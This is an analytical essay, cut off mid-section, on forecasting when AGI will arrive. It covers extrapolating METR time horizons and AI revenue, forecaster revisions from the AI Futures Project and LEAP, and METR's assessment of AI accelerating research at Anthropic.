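Whether benchmark gains have a ratio above 1 depends partly on whether people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predicted different gains. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, for example on the mathematics test FrontierMath. A score that only the early group predicted is therefore some evidence for their view. The article also points out that people can expect AGI late without expecting slow benchmark gains, if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. That doubt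 is reasonable, and high scores will do little to change the timelines of people who hold it.

### Steps that may not lead there

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that AI researchers treated any improvement in their programs as progress along a continuum that ended in full intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing system Watson as first steps towards something much larger, but neither led to it. In Mitchell's view, the recurring obstacle along the supposed continuum is common sense.

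In the terms used above, Dreyfus and Mitchell are saying that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, not that AGI will arrive late. Monkeys would get better at climbing trees at the same rate whether or not the moon was within reach, so their progress is not evidence about whether they can reach it. Because Dreyfus and Mitchell don't dispute the benchmark scores, no score can refute their objection directly.

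The usual reply is that recent gains are much broader than chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas developers now use one general model to write software, sit examinations and control simulated robot arms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such models, grants in *Import AI 455* (2026) that every benchmark has its own flaws, but he relies on the aggregate trend across all of them. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together, so Epoch can sum up a model's performance in one number and lose fairly little information. If each test measured an unrelated skill, a model's score on one would be little help in predicting its score on another.

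The reply is a good objection to the comparison with Deep Blue, but correlated scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. Any two things that grow over time are correlated. Developers have trained each generation of models with more compute and on more kinds of task, which would raise most scores together even if the models had no general ability. A better check would compare models of the same age and size, or use tests that developers could not have prepared for.

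The way researchers choose tests is a more awkward problem. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark makers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work that fills most jobs. Fifty such benchmarks can give consistent results and still share the same bias. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, and that the gap is widening.

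This is the best evidence available for the modern form of the first-step objection, because it compares progress on benchmarks with progress on real work, which the benchmarks should predict. However, it covers only a few months, and Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released enough detail. It also does not show that progress on real work has stopped. If the real-world horizon is growing slowly, the current path may still lead to AGI, but take much longer than the benchmarks suggest.

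Kokotajlo answers the objection by pointing to the past ten years, in which, he says in the AI Futures Project's account of its model, AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another. This is some evidence, since critics who named a barrier in advance were wrong if AI later overcame it. But it is weaker than it sounds, because people stop discussing limitations once AI overcomes them, and those that remain are the harder ones. Kokotajlo still takes two of them seriously: learning on the job and learning from few examples.

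### A test built for novelty

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most benchmarks to a test that developers could not prepare for. It consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored about half a percent when the benchmark was released in March 2026. People can solve every environment. The same models could already complete software tasks that take professionals hours. Mitchell would have predicted that models with great skill at familiar kinds of work could have almost none at something new.

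The scores then rose. In July the foundation verified 30% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another one. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and decides what it can still see of earlier turns. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage that memory. The same model therefore fell well short of people with the standard harness and nearly matched them with the second.

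The right score depends on the question. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, or with Opus 5 in July. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't show further progress, since no time passed between the two scores. But definitions of AGI concern whole systems rather than bare models, and a company selling an AI worker could give it good memory software. On that view, the higher score is legitimate, provided the same software also helps with tasks OpenAI did not have in mind.

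Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that these models can do only what they have practised. Anyone who held that view in March should have thought a score of 62.7% by September unlikely, and now has reason to revise it. How much to revise it is less clear, because the developers had six months to study the test's format, if not the hidden environments, and working out a small game with fixed rules still falls far short of running a laboratory or a law practice. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Mitchell could fairly add that chess also once looked like a test that only general intelligence could pass.

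### How LEAP's panelists moved

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute compared the average expected level in the two surveys.

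| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are small changes for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% ended within one level of where they had started, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. People who see the same news can reasonably move in opposite directions if some had expected more progress than occurred. But the answers are imprecise, so part of the movement is probably noise. The superforecasters started lower than the experts but moved further, ending slightly above where the experts had started.

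A small revision is the right response to expected progress, so the figures don't show that the panel reacted too little. However, another answer from the same survey suggests that it may have. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR's result for the Mythos preview came close to that before the survey closed. Most of that surprise came too late to affect the panel's answers on social impact. Those answers are also an indirect guide to the panel's views on AGI, because AI could reach level 8 impact by 2040 while falling well short of AGI.

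The panel's experts disagreed widely in their early answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. They also note that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

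For one question in those first waves, LEAP's panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, pick each as the best match for reality. In the "rapid" description, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant without transformative effects. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. This result circulates as "experts give a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030", but the 23% is a predicted share of panelists, not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

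The difference can be large. For example, a panelist might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, expect 95% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expect 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. That panelist should answer 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%.

Another problem with using the scenario as evidence is that it overlaps with LEAP's definition of AGI. A system that outcompetes every software engineer and compresses years of research into days already meets much of that definition. "If progress is rapid, AGI by 2030 is likely" is therefore close to true by definition, and it does not show whether the progress seen so far points towards AGI. The overlap is only partial, because LEAP's AGI must also beat strong professionals in every other desk job at a limited price, and a world can be the "best match" for the scenario while falling somewhat short of its description.

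### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Few forecasters have published as many dated revisions, with reasons, as the AI Futures Project. The table gives median forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for AGI, defined as TED-AI. The April 2026 dates are the January medians moved earlier by the group's reported shift of "about 1.5 years sooner".

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
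|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Benchmark trends, plus time to close the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events running behind the scenario; first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
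| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster time-horizon trend; strong new models |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the group) | Same range | METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic |

Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 before the *AI 2027* scenario was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the earlier date because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

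Disappointing AI progress explains less of the move to later dates than newspapers implied. The AI Futures Project's new model, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. The group attributed more of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research than to anything observed in the world. The likelihood ratio doesn't describe this kind of revision, in which forecasters find that they had misjudged what their existing evidence implied. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's later dates are also not independent readings of the evidence, because Kokotajlo endorsed the direction of Greenblatt's argument in August 2025 after a conversation with him.

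In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons. METR had issued a new version of its time-horizon measurements. The forecasters had added results for recent models, including Opus 4.6, and now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

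Three of those four reasons involve Opus 4.6, so multiplying their likelihood ratios could count the same evidence twice. Two pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each raise a forecast from 30% to 63% if they are independent, but only to 46% if they reflect the same fact. Using a model provides slightly different evidence from seeing its test score, so Kokotajlo was justified in updating somewhat further, but probably by less than a list of four reasons suggests.

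Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation of AI research. Applying the rule, they reasoned that if nobody at the companies had believed coding could be automated by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so the fact that some people there do believe it must be at least weak evidence for it.

By August, Kokotajlo put the chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029 at 50%. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and in November they all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance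 of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

An outcome that was given a 4% chance can change a forecast a lot, but its improbability is also a reason to check the measurement. To justify moving from 4% to even odds that the speed-up was real, METR's findings had to be 24 times as probable if it was real as if it wasn't. If they were only ten times as probable, the forecasters should have stopped at 29%. However, the forecasters also had other evidence, and the 4% was a model's output, not their full opinion. The result is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 20% chance, its odds relative to the first model would have risen fivefold. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model went wrong but haven't settled on why.

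Zvi Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says he made only minor revisions after METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's technical document for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and anyone who took that seriously would have found METR's figure only mildly surprising. He does not dispute the direction of the November revisions, but he worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

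Lifland's record gives the complaint some support. His median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 by April 2025. He said he made the 2022 move because he had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. If a forecaster takes full account of each piece of news, the next move should be about as likely to be later as earlier, so the chance of five moves in the same direction would be about 1 in 16. The pattern suggests that he was reacting too little each time, although later in 2025 he moved his median further into the future.

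The forecasters who waited can be defended on the ground that a company's statements about itself are weak evidence. An AI company gains from appearing to accelerate, so it might make such claims whether or not they were true, and an outside investigation should carry a higher likelihood ratio. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the ground that it would help competitors, so readers can't fully repeat the outside check in this case. METR's conclusion can still be strong evidence, but mainly for readers who trust its judgement without seeing what was redacted.

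## Extrapolating a measured trend to AGI

A forecaster who thinks current progress leads to AGI can turn the trend into a date in four steps: choose a measure, estimate how fast it is growing, decide what level would count as AGI, and calculate when the measure will reach that level. The calculation is simple, and most disagreements are about the first three steps.

The measure needs units that people can use to state a target. Nobody knows what an ECI score of 180 would mean for employment, but most people can picture a machine that does a month of a programmer's work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a sound scale, meaning one on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. If he is right, a straight line on a chart doesn't show that AI itself is improving steadily. Forecasters don't need to show that to predict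 a date, because they are only predicting when one measured quantity will reach one level. But the growth rate still has to hold until then, and a flawed scale gives less reason to expect that it will.

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

### How METR measures a time horizon

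METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects software and reasoning tasks, records how long people with the right expertise take to complete them, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The human times predicted the models' success well, as models almost always completed the shortest tasks and failed more often as the tasks got longer. METR attributes this to models struggling to string many steps together, even though they usually have the skills for each step.

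METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is:

odds of success = (H / t)^b

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the model's 50% horizon and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is H / 4^(1/b). The Mythos preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which makes b about 0.84. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about 44%.

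Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. On the curve above, the Mythos preview would have a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. These figures are rough because at such high success rates a few faulty tasks in the test could change the result. The low figures matter to anyone who wants to use AI without checking its work, but they don't imply slower growth. If b stays the same, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and is always about eight doublings behind it. With a doubling every four months, the delay is just over two and a half years.

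Marcus also points out that the graph covers only software tasks. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

### Solving for the date

Once the forecaster has a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target, the formula is:

date = start date + doubling time × log2(target / starting horizon)

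The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, and a work-month of 167 hours is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months, so the horizon would reach a work-month in April 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and for targets of one and three work-years.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) | Three work-years (6,000 hours) |
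|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 196 days | June 2029 | May 2031 | March 2032 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 | September 2032 |

Raising the target from one year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by about six months at a four-month doubling time and by 11 months at a seven-month one. The doubling time has a larger effect because it applies to every doubling. With Kokotajlo's revised inputs from April, for example, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a one-year target forward by 14 months, more than twice the effect of lowering the target from three years to one.

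The targets in the table are milestones for coding. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, extends METR's trend to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. He expects a model that can do year-long coding tasks to manage messier office work lasting days or weeks, which he calls close to AGI but not quite there. A forecast for AGI itself has to add time for the kinds of work that models do less well. If the time horizon for an essential skill is 40 to 100 times shorter than for coding, and both double every four months, that skill reaches any given horizon about two years after coding does.

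Todd also mentions that the last doublings might come faster, because a model that can complete month-long projects may already have most of the skills needed for year-long ones. In that case, the gap between those two targets would almost disappear. The formula leaves out this possibility, along with any acceleration caused by AI itself and any shortage of chips or money that would slow the trend.

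### Choosing which years to fit

For its Time Horizon 1.1 release in January, METR (2026) built a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating from the trend since 2024 instead of the trend since 2019 makes the projected date for a horizon of one work-year almost three years earlier.

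A trend measured over a short recent period reflects current methods, but it includes fewer models and depends heavily on the latest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Between these two models, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. The lower end would make the doubling time 4.7 months, and the upper end 2.1 months.

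The faster growth may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore train models on these problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. For work that is harder to check, the slower long-run trend may be a better guide.

Another reason for caution is that growth may soon slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending. According to Todd, reinforcement learning now accounts for most training compute, so the slowdown should be near if this explanation is right.

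Part of the trend could also come from how METR converts human time into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

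Fithian's correction should make the recent acceleration look larger. By Lee's figures, leading models took 21 months to get from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes, mostly across the easy stretch, then improved 18-fold in the next 14 months across a harder one. But the correction doesn't establish that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks lasting months, which are far beyond most of the data.

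### Measuring horizons longer than a day

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. Each attempt to time a long task occupies an expert for days and may fail.

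A forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR, also tests extrapolation itself. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because growth might have accelerated, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within two months, she had concluded from the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 that her forecast was much too conservative.

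METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update uses the same basic method but adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

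The work-week figure is probably a 50% horizon. Doubling every 3.6 months from 16 hours in the spring gives 35 to 40 hours by September, when Astra came out. This is near the top of Cotra's range for the end of the year, and the pace is still tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not yet appeared. Starting from 40 hours in September, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028, each about nine months earlier than the 80% horizon would at the same doubling time.

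Models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a model with a week-long horizon on checkable work can still fail at something AI researchers do routinely, but two kinds of task are not enough to show how fast judgment is improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the results.

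The human times are another source of error. METR averages the times of people who succeed at a task and treats the result as exact, even if only a few people tried the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with this uncertainty included.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
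| Count people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume every human time is wrong by the typical difference between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the growth rate stays the same. This weakens the criticism in Witkin's *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of its peers. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast date by roughly five months at the current pace.

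But an error that changes with task length would alter the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easy tasks, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Guessed times for the longest tasks could cause a similar error in either direction.

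### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin's other main criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR acknowledged when it introduced them. A program can score every task, and none involves working with other people or AI agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting costs. These limitations would not matter much for forecasting if AI improved equally fast on tidy and messy work. Todd notes that METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set, but a program can score even those.

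Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

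In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts such figures into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Google published similar data, for a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. Before converting the OpenAI figure, Naam raised it to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. He compares the results with the horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points.

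| Comparison | Real-work 80% horizon | Gap | Benchmark horizon implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI-based estimate and OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times | About 9 hours |
| ECI-based estimate and Google | 9 minutes | 41 times | About 6 hours |

According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that these charts are badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth.

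Some of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, but someone who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Naam notes that METR understood this. A tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to a factor of three to four. His benchmark horizons are also predictions from ECI scores, so they include any conversion error. METR's last published 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although that compares a spring model with October's work.

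A constant gap between benchmark performance and real work delays the forecast by a fixed amount. Naam grants that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five, or 20 months at four months per doubling. The target may already include this delay. Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew that benchmark hours exaggerate real ability, which is one reason to require a benchmark horizon as long as a year. With a 33-fold gap, 2,000 benchmark hours correspond to about 60 hours of real work. Someone who adds 20 months for the gap and still requires a full year of real work may be counting the same difficulty twice.

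Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check of this, if success follows the type of curve METR uses and tasks average about 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
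| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

Progress on real work is only a little slower than on METR's tasks when measured at 50% success, but far slower at 80%. The results differ because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80% figures are much less certain because they are extrapolated to tasks of around 15 minutes from data on tasks of at least two hours. Still, they are consistent with Naam's view that reliability on real work is improving slowly, while the 50% figures give little support to his broader claim that AI is improving much more slowly than forecast.

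Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon on real tasks would reach one work-month in late 2029 if it doubled every four months, but not until around 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. Seven months of data can't show which pace will last. The Russian technology site iXBT also reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warns its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points.

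METR has also tried a measure closer to real research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed takes human contributors about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would have taken people roughly 16 and 24 hours. Two older models made no real progress.

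These gains are small, but they are hard to attribute to tidy benchmarks, because the models started from a program that volunteers had already improved many times. The task also had a clear score. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the project's maintainer thought many of the models' ideas were unoriginal.

### Extrapolating revenue

Customers' spending offers a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test tasks. Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, because companies won't keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. He puts the annualised revenue of leading AI companies at around $100 billion and asks when it would reach $10 trillion, a hundredfold increase. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed is:

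years = ln(100) / ln(g)

Todd reports that revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue would reach the target in 4.2 years (late 2030) if it grew threefold a year, or in 2.7 years (mid-2029) if it grew 5.5-fold a year. As with time horizons, the projected date depends on which years the forecaster expects to be typical.

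The $10 trillion target is harder to defend than the growth rate. Todd argues that systems earning that much a year would probably be close to AGI, in the sense of doing most remote work. Their revenue would be equal to nearly a tenth of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how chatbots alone could earn that. But AI could earn a great deal by doing checkable work very well while people still handled judgment and long projects. Todd considers a future in which AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks but remains a tool. He expects revenue to stop growing in that case, but he doesn't show that it would stop below $10 trillion.

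AGI could also arrive with much lower revenue. Revenue depends on price as well as usefulness, and competition between similar models could make even very capable AI cheap. Businesses may also take years to reorganise around a new system. If revenue triples each year, every threefold change in the target moves the date by one year. A target of $1 trillion would bring it forward to late 2028, and one of $30 trillion would push it back to late 2031.

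Extrapolating revenue and extrapolating time horizons both give AGI dates around 2029 or 2030. This agreement adds less support than two independent estimates would, because much of the recent revenue comes from coding, the skill that METR measures. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. If progress in coding doesn't carry over to other work, both extrapolations will give dates that are too early.

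## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolating time horizons or revenue assumes that future growth will resemble growth in some past period. Growth could be faster than that if AI companies use their models to do AI research, because each better model would help build the next one.

### How the feedback loop works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model does more and better research. That extra labour raises total research effort, which also depends on the compute available for experiments. More effort leads to better algorithms, which produce a more capable model.

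Davidson's key question is whether this loop can accelerate while compute stays fixed. In a simple model (not his own), three numbers determine the answer. Software efficiency here means the capability developers get from a given amount of compute.

- a is how many times research labour doubles when software efficiency doubles once.
- b is how many times total effort doubles when labour doubles once and compute stays fixed.
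- c is how many times total effort must double, after each doubling of efficiency, to keep progress at the same pace.

Progress speeds up if a × b is greater than c. The number c is above zero because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. The table uses invented values, with b = 0.5, c = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| a | a × b | Months for each of the first four doublings |
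|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 |

In the bottom row, efficiency would become infinite after 41 months, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop it.

Faster progress alone doesn't show that a × b exceeds c. With the values in the top row, a new model that suddenly quadrupled a company's research labour would double the pace of software progress, but diminishing returns would then slowly erase the gain. Companies also keep adding staff and compute, which can hold the pace steady even when the loop alone would not sustain it.

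### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts of a future model's results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

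The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

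The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the same pace as before.

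Other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.7. The attribution to AI matters as much as the size of the speed-up, because a gain from a one-off improvement in method would give no reason to expect another. The attribution is also harder to check, because Anthropic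 redacted METR's reasons for it.

People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR concluded that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit it together.

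Bot Mutiny also mentions a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. More reassuringly, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, so its conclusion went against its prior belief.

### Anthropic's own statements

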